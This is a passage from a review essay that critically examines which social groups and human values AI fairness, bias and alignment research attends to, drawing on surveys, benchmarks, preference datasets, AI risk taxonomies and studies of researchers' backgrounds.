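The totals also combine papers that measure different things. Ghosh and Wilson found that 155 of their 189 papers (82%) never define "bias" in words. Of these, 61 give examples, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is male. The other 94 rely on a formula or a score, such as the difference between the number of men and the number of women in a set of image search results. Both kinds of paper count as research on gender bias, though success on one test is weak evidence of success on the other.

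"Undefined" is a little harsh for those 94, since a formula shows exactly what a researcher measured. But the formula usually comes without a reason to think that a higher score means more harm to someone. Blodgett and colleagues had already made the same criticism of language research in a well-known 2020 review. Ghosh and Wilson found only three later papers that explicitly referred to that review's advice when defining bias. Their abstract and introduction give conflicting figures for how many of the papers without a definition are recent, so it is hard to tell whether the practice is becoming less common.

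Some people get little attention even within a heavily studied category. Gender is the most studied category in the field, but 138 of the 151 papers on it treat it as having two values, male and female, so people who are neither are mostly left out. Of those 138 papers, 114 acknowledge this as a limitation. The remaining 13 papers on gender go beyond two values, and they number about a third as many as the papers that cover religion.

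Researchers still narrow categories in this way, even when a benchmark offers more. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026), which tests whether language learners' mistakes change a model's bias, keeps only the gender, race and religion categories. In one of its tests, religion covers only Muslims and Christians. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) uses BOLD, a text-completion benchmark that covers five topics including religion and political ideology, but compares only men with women and Black people with white people. These choices are reasonable for studies with another main question, but they mean that a benchmark's long list of categories is poor evidence that anyone uses them all.

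According to *Inspect India Evals* (2026), BharatBBQ, the Indian extension of BBQ, covers seven religious groups, including Sikhs, Jains and Parsis. Its 13 categories also include caste, tribal community, linguistic group and whether someone comes from a city or a village.

### Class, caste and disability

Social class leaves clear traces in language. In the 1960s the linguist William Labov asked clerks in New York department stores for items he knew were on the fourth floor, and found that clerks in expensive stores pronounced the r's more often. A speech recognizer or an essay grader could pick up on such differences. Yet for *Impoverished Language Technology* (2024), Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy searched the ACL Anthology for terms such as "social class", "caste" and "income" and found 78 papers, only about 20 of which dealt substantially with class. The Anthology held more than 100,000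 papers when Ghosh and Wilson downloaded its records a year later.

Even the count of 20 papers overstates how much research there is on class bias. Several of them predict people's income from their Twitter posts, three collect data on class but don't use it, four are about technology for poorer regions, and one is about caste. The search covered only titles and abstracts in one archive, but a paper that examined class in depth would probably mention it there.

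Cercas Curry and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the difficulty of measuring class. Researchers usually record gender or race with one question. Class takes at least four, on topics such as education, income and occupation, and many people find questions about their salary rude. Most researchers use a single proxy instead, and one paper in the survey used restaurant prices. *SocioEval* (2026), a newer test for socioeconomic bias, still describes the subject as relatively unexplored.

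Research on disability is also comparatively sparse, according to *AccessEval* (2025). *DisaBench* (2026) notes that disability is just one of nine categories in BBQ. Researchers have found that toxicity filters rate text as more toxic when it merely mentions disability, and that models judge insults to disabled people as less harmful than disabled people do. *DisaBench* therefore used raters with disabilities.

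There is some evidence that the choice of groups matters. *IndiCASA* (2025) measured stereotypes about five characteristics in an Indian setting, and bias scores for disability were consistently high across models. Vedula and colleagues found much stronger bias on caste than on gender, but two models in *IndiCASA* scored similarly on both. Phi-3.5-mini scored 32.5 on caste and 33.0 on gender, and Gemma-3 1B scored 17.1 and 15.9. The two tests use different methods and models, so their scores are not comparable. Still, caste bias does not always exceed gender bias, and the claim that models do worst on caste rests mainly on one experiment.

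*IndiCASA* also reports that Gemma models often refused to answer prompts that named a caste or religion. Refusing a direct question can make a model look unbiased, which is a good reason to use hints, as Vedula and colleagues did.

### Sexual orientation and language

Sexual orientation appears in 12 of the papers that Gupta and colleagues counted and in two of those that Chen and colleagues counted. Tests in languages other than English have begun to appear. For *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), researchers translated English stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people into Dutch and surveyed people on whether they recognized them. The survey was necessary because a stereotype that is common in the United States may mean nothing in the Netherlands. It also showed that single categories describe people poorly, since ten of the 15 respondents who identified as queer chose at least one other identity as well.

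Language affects every other category, because a test of gender bias in English reveals little about how a model treats women who write to it in Hausa. More than 90% of the papers in Gupta and colleagues' survey focus on English. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) reviewed 106 articles that cover more than one language. It split their benchmarks into 376 single-language tests and found that 64% were in Indo-European languages, the family that includes English, Spanish and Hindi. Five of the world's 35 most widely spoken languages, among them Hausa and Javanese, had no tests. Another nine, including Swahili and Persian, had fewer than five each. Since this second survey left out the large body of work in English alone, the literature as a whole must be more lopsided.

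### Combinations of attributes

Counting studies by attribute, such as race or gender, doesn't show how many examine groups defined by more than one, such as Black women or disabled Muslims. Research on these groups is called intersectional, and there is little of it. Soremekun and colleagues found only three studies of intersectional bias in software-engineering venues, and Chen and colleagues also report that most work examines one attribute at a time.

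Ghosh and Wilson's figures may overstate how many papers study intersections. They report that 34 papers study the intersection of gender and race, and 59 the intersection of gender with something else. These two numbers and the 58 papers on gender alone add up to exactly 151, the total for gender, so they seem to have counted every paper covering gender and another attribute as intersectional, whether or not it tested them in combination. For example, a paper could compare men with women, and then Black people with white people, without testing how a model treats Black women.

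Nine attributes make 36 pairs and even more combinations of three. Newer tests cover a few of these combinations. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests race combined with gender and race combined with socioeconomic status, and finds that outcomes could be uneven across the combined groups even where the measured disparities were low. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) presents a benchmark that can be configured for different combinations. Its quality check removes combinations deemed biologically impossible and family roles that contradict a person's gender. This removes nonsensical combinations, but a strict check of this kind could also exclude real people, such as a transgender man who is pregnant.

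### Fair on each attribute, unfair to a subgroup

Testing attributes separately can miss severe discrimination. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, showed this with a simple example. Here is a milder version of it. A hiring program considers 400 applicants, 100 from each of four groups, and invites this many to an interview:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
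| Black applicants | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| All applicants | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

An auditor who checks gender finds that the program invites 50% of men and 50% of women to interview. An auditor who checks race also finds a rate of 50% for each group. The program passes both tests, even though Black women are only a quarter as likely as Black men to get an interview, and white men's chances are as low as Black women's.

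Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. It can happen by accident. They found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which programs adjusted with common fairness methods often passed the single-attribute tests but still treated combined groups very unequally.

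Auditors can check subgroups too, but they can't demand equal treatment for every possible one, because any program that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. They therefore have to specify in advance which kinds of subgroup count, such as all combinations of the recorded attributes. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case. In practice, ordinary learning algorithms can often find it, and the researchers tried this approach on crime data with 18 protected attributes.

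They also had to decide how much a small subgroup should matter. Their measure of unfairness is

size of the subgroup × gap between its rate and the overall rate,

where size is its share of the population. For the Black women in the example, this is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Now take a subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants and never gets an interview. Its score is 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, so it looks 15 times less serious, although the program rejects every member. There is a statistical reason for the discount, because rates for small groups are unreliable. The cost falls on small minorities, who are also the people least likely to have papers written about them.

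Ghosh and Wilson use "fairness gerrymandering" more loosely, for a model that is fair on gender but biased on attributes that researchers ignore. Kearns and colleagues' audit would not catch this bias, because it can combine only the attributes it is given. If the hiring data had no column for caste, the program could pass the audit on race, gender and every combination of the two while rejecting nearly all Dalit women.

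## Which values machine learning and alignment research names

Counting groups shows whom researchers have in mind, but not which values they think are worth protecting. A paper on religious bias may test whether a model insults Muslims without mentioning piety. Several teams have therefore searched papers and training data for values instead of groups.

### What influential papers praised

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read the 100 most cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Abeba Birhane also led the separate count of FAccT and AIES papers described above. The team defined a "value" as any property that people consider desirable in research, so speed and accuracy count as well as justice.

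The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and marked every value that a sentence presented as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, so that they would notice if these were missing, and added new values as they read. A sentence could count toward several values, so one claiming that a new method beats older ones on many datasets and runs faster would count for performance, generalization and efficiency. In all, they annotated more than 3,500 sentences.

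Performance appeared in 96 of the 100 papers, generalization in 89, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight papers did not mention any societal need the work might serve, and only four connected their work to such a need with any rigor. Ninety-eight did not mention possible harm.

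Many of these papers had little reason to discuss justice. One describes a fast way to project a vector onto a geometric shape, which has no obvious bearing on human dignity. Researchers can also argue that other conferences cover such questions. That argument is weaker for the papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesizing video, which also didn't mention surveillance or deepfakes.

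Technical values can also involve choices about people. Birhane and colleagues point out that the papers nearly always measured performance as an average in which each case counts equally. If a speech recognizer serves 1,000 people and fails only the 20 who have a strong regional accent, its accuracy is still 98%. Efficiency can involve a similar choice. Of the 84 papers that valued efficiency, only about 15% valued needing few resources. More often, efficiency was a way to train larger models or use more data.

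The ranking of values is more reliable than the labels on single papers. When two people annotated the same paper, their agreement on its values was 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they largely agreed on which values were most common overall. The sample is also old, with no papers after 2019, and covers only the most cited work.

### Ten values in 226,600 abstracts

Reading by hand limits a study to a few hundred papers. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) automated the reading in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, which covered 226,600 abstracts published from 2013 to 2022 in 86 conferences and journals.

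Three of the researchers first read 100 abstracts and settled on ten common values: performance, novelty, efficiency, generalizability, openness, simplicity, understanding, usability, "integrity" (which combines fairness, bias, privacy and ethics) and implications for society. Two researchers then labeled 1,032 sentences by hand, and the team used some of these to build a word list for each value. On sentences set aside for testing, the lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on F1, a measure that is high only when a detector finds most of the relevant sentences and flags few irrelevant ones. For at least five values, the lists did better than a language model that had seen a few examples.

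Different fields stress different values. Computer vision abstracts emphasize performance, generalizability and novelty, while operating systems abstracts emphasize efficiency and performance. Abstracts in fields that combine computing with another subject, such as computational biology, are more likely than those in traditional computer science to mention openness and less likely to mention novelty.

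In the AI fields (robotics, computer vision, language processing and machine learning), seven of the ten values became more common between 2013 and 2022. Jiang and colleagues don't say which seven. Only two of the ten, integrity and implications for society, are plainly ethical, so all seven could be among the other eight. The increase is therefore not evidence that AI researchers now write more about fairness or privacy. Jiang and colleagues think researchers have learned to state their values more clearly, which could happen without any change in what researchers care about.

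The method is also poorly suited to finding neglected values. Birhane and colleagues tested automatic labeling on their own papers and found that it favored values that are easy to spot and missed those expressed more subtly. In Jiang and colleagues' study, a value also had to be common in the first 100 abstracts to get on the list, so piety and community would be left out if researchers hardly ever write about them. Privacy and fairness share a category, so one could rise while the other fell without changing the total.

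### How alignment papers treat human values

A paper on computer vision can reasonably leave human values to someone else. This excuse is harder to accept for research on value alignment.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 alignment papers. They started with four "seed" papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them and concerned value alignment. They ranked these by citations and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two people then read each remaining paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines values and whether it specifies whose values it means.

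Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and 91% don't say whose values the system should follow. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% start from principles.

People's preferences can differ from their values. Someone may value honesty and still prefer the chatbot answer that flatters their poem. They may also value a tradition, such as a weekly day of rest, that never comes up when they compare two answers. Smart and colleagues trace the reliance on preferences to economics, where theorists often infer what people want from what they choose. They found that 87% of the papers use some form of utility maximization, in which each outcome gets a number and the goal is to find the choice with the highest expected total.

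Smart and colleagues also asked whether papers describe values "thinly" or "thickly". A thin description might reduce respect to a score from 1 to 5. A thick one would explain how people in a particular community show respect to their elders, and why that matters to them. They classified 66% of the papers as thin and 3% as thick.

In alignment researchers' defense, many of these papers propose a better training method, such as one that can handle ties between two answers, and leave whoever supplies the data to decide which values to teach. One paper in the sample says its approach works with any ethical outlook, given enough feedback. But readers still need to know who gave the feedback. One of the seed papers, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that the procedure aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, "mostly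 our labelers and researchers".

Smart and colleagues report that only 29 of the 94 papers in their sample give the number of people who rated answers, and that most of those 29 had fewer than 100 raters. They also report that 77% of the papers with human raters don't give the number, but the 29 and the 77% can't both be right. If the 29 papers that give the number were the other 23%, there would be about 126 papers with human raters, which is more than the whole sample.

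Some researchers now use a language model instead of people to judge the answers. Many others use a ready-made set of values (helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty), and often the same Anthropic dataset.

### How far to trust the 79%, 82% and 91%

The choice of seed papers partly explains the dominance of preferences. The four seeds are *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and the OpenAI paper, all of which concern learning from human feedback or preferences. People who use these methods have much more reason to cite these papers than a philosopher writing about justice or an engineer who derives rules from human rights law.

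So the 82% describes one tradition within alignment research and may be well above the figure for the whole field. The same is true of the 87% that use utility maximization, which Smart and colleagues call unsurprising because it is built into these training methods. A fairer test would add seed papers from other traditions, such as Iason Gabriel's philosophical article *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Still, the tradition sampled here produced the chatbots people use, so its habits matter more than those of a small school of theorists.

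The sample also stops in 2024 and favors papers that already had many citations. Smart and colleagues describe a recent "pluralist turn" toward methods that allow for people with different values, but much of that work is probably too new to be included.

The other problem is that the readers often disagreed. The table gives the main findings with the share of papers on which two readers gave the same answer, and with kappa, which corrects that share for chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means the readers agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

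| Finding in Smart and colleagues | Share of papers | Readers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Treats values as preferences | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximization | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Does not say whose values | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Describes values thinly | 66% | 53% | 0.24 |
| Does not define values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

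Agreement of 75% on whether a paper defines values sounds respectable, but most of it could be luck. If 79% of all answers are "no", two readers who answered at random in that proportion would agree

0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67,

or 67% of the time. The real readers did only slightly better than that. It is odd that this question caused so much trouble, since it looks like one of the easiest on the list. Perhaps the readers had different ideas of how much explanation amounts to a definition.

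The finding holds in a weaker form. If the 79% is the share of "no" answers from all readers combined, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, then both readers found no definition in about two thirds of the papers (79% minus half of 25%). This estimate is rough because the readers settled some disagreements by discussion, but two thirds is still a large share for research whose stated subject is human values.

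Other findings are too unreliable to use. Smart and colleagues say that most papers look at values in individuals rather than in communities, which would matter a great deal for communal values. But kappa on that question was 0.03, so the readers agreed barely more often than by chance. Smart and colleagues give their overall agreement as around 85%, but the 15 rows of their own table average 70%. They say that the questions were hard to reduce to two or three possible answers and that they don't regard their questionnaire as an objective instrument.

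Birhane co-authored both this study and the earlier one, so they are not fully independent. Both teams started out critical of the field, and less critical readers might have judged borderline papers more generously.

### What the preference data are about

Training data might reveal which values alignment papers mean, even if the papers rarely say. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for these values in a public Anthropic dataset of chosen and rejected answers.

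They first built a list of values by searching nine journals in philosophy and in the study of science and technology for the phrase "human value". They sorted what they found into seven categories. Five annotators then assigned 6,501 items from the dataset to one category each:

| Value | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 2,403 | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 1,999 | 30.75% |
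| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 203 | 3.12% |

In a trial on 200 items, the annotators agreed well (0.85 after correcting for chance), so the categories are at least clear enough for different people to apply the same way.

The categories mostly record what a conversation is about, so they are weak evidence that the dataset teaches models to care a great deal about information and very little about justice. For example, a question about where to get a flu shot counts as information seeking, while one about how to buy a slave counts as justice and rights, even though the assistant only replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?"

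An item can count toward a value even when it could train a model to do the opposite, as one of Obi and colleagues' examples shows. A user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant goes along with it and suggests changing the definition of a woman. Raters had chosen this answer over the alternative. Obi and colleagues filed the item under civility and tolerance, but they also cite it as an unethical answer that could do harm if a company trained a model on it.

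What a model learns from a pair depends on how the two answers differ. In a common method, the Bradley–Terry model, each answer gets a score r, and the estimated chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters, so anything the answers share, including the topic of the request, cancels out. Suppose one answer to the flu-shot question invents a clinic and the other admits it doesn't know where the user lives. A rater who picks the second answer rewards honesty, but the item is still counted as information seeking, not honesty.

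Obi and colleagues' later results support this reading. They trained a classifier on the hand-labeled items, ran it on the whole Anthropic dataset, and reported the chosen and rejected answers separately. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen side and 33.71% of the rejected side, while justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. If these labels captured what raters were rewarding, the two sides should differ.

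The topic still matters because a model can learn what people think about slavery or cruelty only from conversations where those subjects come up, and 203 items cannot cover many situations. This is the stronger part of Obi and colleagues' argument. They accept that uneven numbers need not make a model worse, and worry more that the few examples on justice lack variety. Whether 3% is too little depends on what it is compared with. People probably ask chatbots for information far more often than they ask about rights, so the data may resemble ordinary use.

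Obi and colleagues also ran their classifier on two other datasets and report even smaller shares for justice and rights, at 0.17% in one and 0.04% in OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons. These figures deserve little weight because 16% of the 500 labels that people checked were wrong, and at that error rate, wrong labels can easily outnumber correct ones in a category with a share of 0.04%. For WebGPT, they also used only one of the two answers to each question, so the result doesn't show which answer people preferred.

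### Which risks appear in lists of AI risks

Safety researchers tend to write about risks more than values, but a list of risks shows what its authors want to protect. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, have collected such lists since 2024. The version they published in March 2026 covers 74 documents that classify AI risks, among them journal articles, preprints and government and industry reports. They extracted 1,725 risks and sorted most of them into 24 types. Here are some of the results:

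| Type of risk | Share of documents | Share of all risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | 5% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 49% | 7% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 4% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 3% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 1% |
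| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 7% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |

More documents mention discrimination than any other type of risk, including weapons and loss of control. This is compatible with the evidence that fairness and safety researchers often ignore each other, because people who write a general list of risks try to be complete, and a single line on discrimination counts as a mention. Even so, the average document covers only about eight of the 24 types.

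The two columns can suggest different levels of attention to the same risk. Risks from interacting AI systems appear in only 7% of the documents and loss of human agency appears in 34%, yet each accounts for about 3% of all the risks. A few documents evidently discuss interacting systems at length, while the rest leave them out.

These figures measure attention among people who write lists, not shares of all research. Slattery and colleagues generally excluded documents about a single category of risk, so a hundred papers on discrimination alone would add nothing to that category's 63%. The same holds for work on AI welfare. For example, they cite the report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), but it is not among the 74 documents.

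The lists also influence one another. Three of the 74 have the same first author, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind, and cover similar risks. Slattery and colleagues based their own categories on one of these three, then added new ones for risks that didn't fit. So a risk can look widely recognized partly because later authors copied an influential early list.

The ranking has changed little as the collection has grown. According to FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*, 63% of the documents in the first version covered discrimination, 61% covered privacy and 2% covered AI welfare. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes the most recent expansion, which added nine documents and about 200 risks. Discrimination is still at 63%, and AI welfare has risen to 3%, only two of the 74 documents.

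Laws and policies show a similar gap for AI welfare. The MIT AI Risk Repository team had a language model rate which risks are covered by the documents in AGORA, a collection of AI governance texts. AI welfare and rights is first on the list of least-covered risks. Environmental harm is also on that list, although more than a third of the 74 risk documents mention it, so some concerns that are familiar to researchers get little attention in laws and policies. In April 2026, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* announced an extension of this work to more than 1,000 documents.

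### AI welfare, animals, religion and community

AI welfare is at least on the list, so its attention ratio can be calculated. The average type of risk appears in about 35% of the documents. If every type deserved equal coverage, the ratio would be about 0.09 for AI welfare (3% divided by 35%) and 1.8 for discrimination.

Equal coverage is a weak baseline here because nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences. Even two documents may be plenty if they can't, but if they can, people might be able to harm an enormous number of them. Slattery and colleagues argue that the subject deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out sentience in increasingly advanced systems. That is a reasonable case for some research, but not for any particular amount.

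Animals have no category of their own among the 24 types. They appear in the description of AI welfare, but only as an example of beings that already have some rights. Pollution from data centers may harm animals, but that would count as environmental harm. An AI system that helps a factory farm keep more hens in less space has no obvious place on the list. In *Value Imprint*, animals share a category with human justice and rights. The 203 items in that category include a conversation about whether it is wrong to hit a dog, but the published totals don't show how many others concern animals.

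Religion is easy to miscount because it can mean a group people belong to or a value they hold. The papers on religion in Ghosh and Wilson's sample are about bias, mainly whether systems treat believers worse than other people. But a Muslim may also want help keeping the Ramadan fast. A health chatbot that keeps urging her to eat lunch could score perfectly on a test of religious stereotypes and still work against something she cares about deeply.

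None of the studies above has a separate category for this kind of religious value. Slattery and colleagues' definition of discrimination lists race, gender and "other sensitive characteristics", which covers believers as a group. Obi and colleagues include spiritual health, but as one part of well-being. The closest entry in the risk repository may be a warning that an AI system could use Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander art without respecting its symbolic meaning. That warning appears under the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, next to copyright and artists' incomes.

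Community gets a little more attention, but usually as something harmed by another problem. Slattery and colleagues mention weaker social ties under overreliance on AI, since people may withdraw from one another and spend their time with chatbots instead. They mention social cohesion under pollution of the information ecosystem, a risk that appears in 16% of the documents. That figure does not show how many of those documents discuss community itself.

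A missing category is weaker evidence of neglect than a low count. The 3% for AI welfare is a measurement, though a narrow one. These studies give no figures for animals, religious practice or community, and researchers may have written a good deal about them in places the studies didn't search. A missing category is still some evidence, because each team chose its categories partly from what earlier authors had written, and a value that few of them named would be unlikely to get one.

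## Whether researchers' backgrounds explain what they study

One common explanation for the gaps in AI research is that researchers study what matters to people like themselves, and that few of them are devout, poor or from outside the West. The argument has three premises:

1. AI researchers come from a narrow range of backgrounds.
2. People from different backgrounds rank values differently.
3. Researchers' own rankings largely determine what the field studies.

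If all three are true, values that matter mainly to people outside the field will get little attention from it.

The argument is related to an older debate in sociology. Tao and Varshney (2021), in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, trace it to Robert Merton, who wrote about the "insider doctrine" in 1972. The strong version of the doctrine holds that only members of a group can understand it, while a weaker version holds that members ask different questions about it. The argument about AI research needs only the weaker version. Merton thought outsiders were useful too, because they notice things that insiders take for granted.

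### How narrow the field is

Research on AI bias is very concentrated by country. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 692 publications, nearly all from 2015 or later. Of these, 48.7% had a first author at a US institution and 2.9% (20 papers) had one in India. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and India nearly 18%, so the US share of papers is about 11 times its share of the population, while India's is about one sixth of its share.

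The concentration is greatest in work on general fairness, where 58.3% of papers had a US first author. Shrestha and colleagues think this matters more than concentration elsewhere, because researchers in areas such as health care borrow definitions and methods from general fairness. Only 1.3% of general fairness papers had a first author from a Chinese institution, compared with 17.2% of papers on language models.

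Shrestha and colleagues searched mainly English-language databases that favor the Global North, so they probably missed some work from other regions. They doubt that wider coverage would reverse the pattern. They also counted where authors work rather than where they come from, which is a bigger problem for the argument because a researcher who grew up in a Dalit family in Bihar and now works at Stanford counts as American.

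The pattern is different for gender. Tint (2025), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, looked up the top 50 authors in the ACL Anthology's search results for each of 15 keywords. Women made up 34% of the authors for "bias", "fairness" and "ethics", but only 18% for the 12 other topics, such as machine translation. However, fairness research was more concentrated in the West, with only 10% of its authors working in Asia, compared with 27% for the other topics.

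The people whose data is used in fairness research are also mostly Western. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined 128 papers from the FAccT conferences of 2018 to 2022 that used data on people from identifiable countries. In 84% of them, everyone came from the West, and in 63% everyone came from the United States. But 90 of the 128 papers recruited nobody and relied entirely on existing datasets, such as a table of incomes from the US census. The 84% therefore partly reflects which data were available, and is only weak evidence of whom the researchers cared about.

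None of these counts covers safety researchers. The claim that they are a narrow group is based mostly on the field's ties to effective altruism, which are evidence about researchers' ideas but only weak evidence about their gender or nationality.

### Who ranks which values highest

The best evidence that AI professionals and the public have different priorities comes from a US survey reported in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022). Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues recruited a sample of 743 people matched to the US population, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks, such as labeling data) and 175 AI practitioners. After they removed inattentive respondents, the groups had 516, 607 and 140 people, respectively.

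Respondents first chose the five most important of 12 values. In the public sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose privacy, performance and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

Respondents then rated how important particular values were in specific cases, such as a bank using AI to screen loan applications. Practitioners rated most values, including fairness, lower than the public did. The two results are compatible, since someone can rank fairness above safety and still think neither matters very much.

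Jakesch and colleagues estimated how each characteristic affected the ratings. The baseline is a white man from the public sample judging the bank's system, who would rate the importance of fairness at 0.81. These are some of the estimated changes:

| Difference from the baseline | Change in the fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Judging a film-streaming service | −0.18 |
| AI practitioner | −0.057 |
| Black respondent | +0.08 |
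| Liberal political leaning | +0.056 |
| Familiar with research on users | +0.055 |
| Woman | +0.05 |
| Has experienced discrimination | +0.004 (could be chance) |

The kind of system mattered more to fairness ratings than anything about the respondent. Together, all the factors in the statistical model, including the kind of system, accounted for only about 11% of the variation in ratings. Backgrounds shift people's values, but these shifts are small compared with the differences among people who share a background.

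Political leaning predicted who puts fairness first better than personal experience of discrimination did. Liberals were 15.5% more likely than conservatives to choose fairness when it conflicted with a system's performance. People who had experienced discrimination were as undecided about that choice as everyone else, but they favored fairness more when it conflicted with privacy. Among practitioners, 52% called themselves liberal, twice the share in the public sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference explains about 27% of the gap between practitioners and the public on fairness.

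Women and Black people were less common among the practitioners than in the public sample, which explains about 15% of the overall gap in ratings between the two groups. But women rated all seven values in this part of the survey, including performance, higher than men did, and by similar amounts. Hiring more women might therefore raise attention to ethics in general without much changing how that attention is divided among values. Alternatively, women may simply have used the top of the scale more.

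The sample of practitioners may not be representative. Most of them (156 of 175) answered an open call on Twitter, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI ethics probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do. Many may not have been researchers, and the survey predates ChatGPT.

The survey also can't show whether the public cares more than practitioners about piety or tradition. Jakesch and colleagues adapted a questionnaire by Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values includes tradition, but they replaced his values with 12 drawn mostly from published AI ethics guidelines. Neither tradition nor religion is among the 12. The survey was meant to find practitioners' blind spots, but it could detect differences only over the values on this list.

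People also may not use their stated values at work. In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents about dilemmas such as an agent that schedules factory shifts in a way that disadvantages some workers. Most rarely appealed to any of the 12 values. They talked instead about the law, company policy or the customer's right to decide, and one software engineer asked whether a note-taking program is to blame if somebody uses it to plan a robbery. Eleven interviews can't establish how common this is, but they show how someone could sincerely rank dignity first in a survey and still defer to the customer when building a product.

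### Do researchers' values steer their topics?

Some direct evidence comes from machine learning itself. Tao and Varshney collected 71,605 machine-learning papers from a large preprint archive and found that 1,077 of them, or 1.5%, also carried the label "computers and society". They then used software to estimate the gender and ethnicity of the 103,094 authors from their names. The table compares authors who had written no papers with that label and authors who had written nothing else:

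| Estimated share of authors | No papers on society | Only papers on society |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20.9% | 27.4% |
| Asian | 37.0% | 26.6% |
| White | 49.7% | 56.6% |
| Hispanic | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| Black | 5.7% | 7.1% |

Tao and Varshney conclude that researchers from underrepresented groups are more likely to work on machine learning and society. Their evidence is reasonable for women but weak for Black and Hispanic researchers. The largest change in the table is the drop in Asian authors' share, which necessarily raises the combined share of the other groups. Among non-Asian authors alone, the Black share rises from 9.0% to 9.7% and the Hispanic share from 12.2% to 13.2%. Differences this small could easily come from errors in the software used to classify authors by ethnicity, which was trained on US census and Florida voter records but applied to authors from all over the world.

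The higher share of women in fairness research also has several possible explanations. Women may choose fairness because they have faced unfair treatment, as the argument assumes. Tint accepts this as a partial explanation but suggests others. Fairness groups may be more welcoming, students may follow role models of their own gender, and large technology companies, where leading female researchers are more common, may encourage fairness work. If women move into fairness because other subfields are unwelcoming, their presence there is weak evidence of what they value.

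Researchers sometimes study subjects connected to their own lives, but they can still leave out people like themselves. Most of Shrestha's team work in Nepal, and they cite their own earlier finding that language models show forms of bias in a Nepali setting that standard tests don't fully capture. Tao and Varshney describe two sociologists, both single mothers, whose background drew them to study the work that mothers do for their children's schooling. The sociologists ended up including only mothers from two-parent families, because schools treated those families as the norm.

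Nauta, Karimi and Jaramillo (2025), in *How is the Socio-Demographic Background of Researchers in AI & ML Related*, tested the link between authors and values more directly. They started with highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers that Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues had labeled by hand for values. They then extended these labels to other papers from the same conferences and years by comparing reference lists. For example, two papers that each cite 30 works and share 10 of them cite 50 different works between them, so their similarity is 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2. Papers with references similar enough to those of a "moral" paper were also classed as moral. They found no statistically significant relationship between the diversity of author teams and how their papers were classed.

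That null result is weak. When people checked the labels, they found that papers with similar references did not reliably share values. Mislabeling shrinks any real difference between groups:

measured difference = true difference × (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

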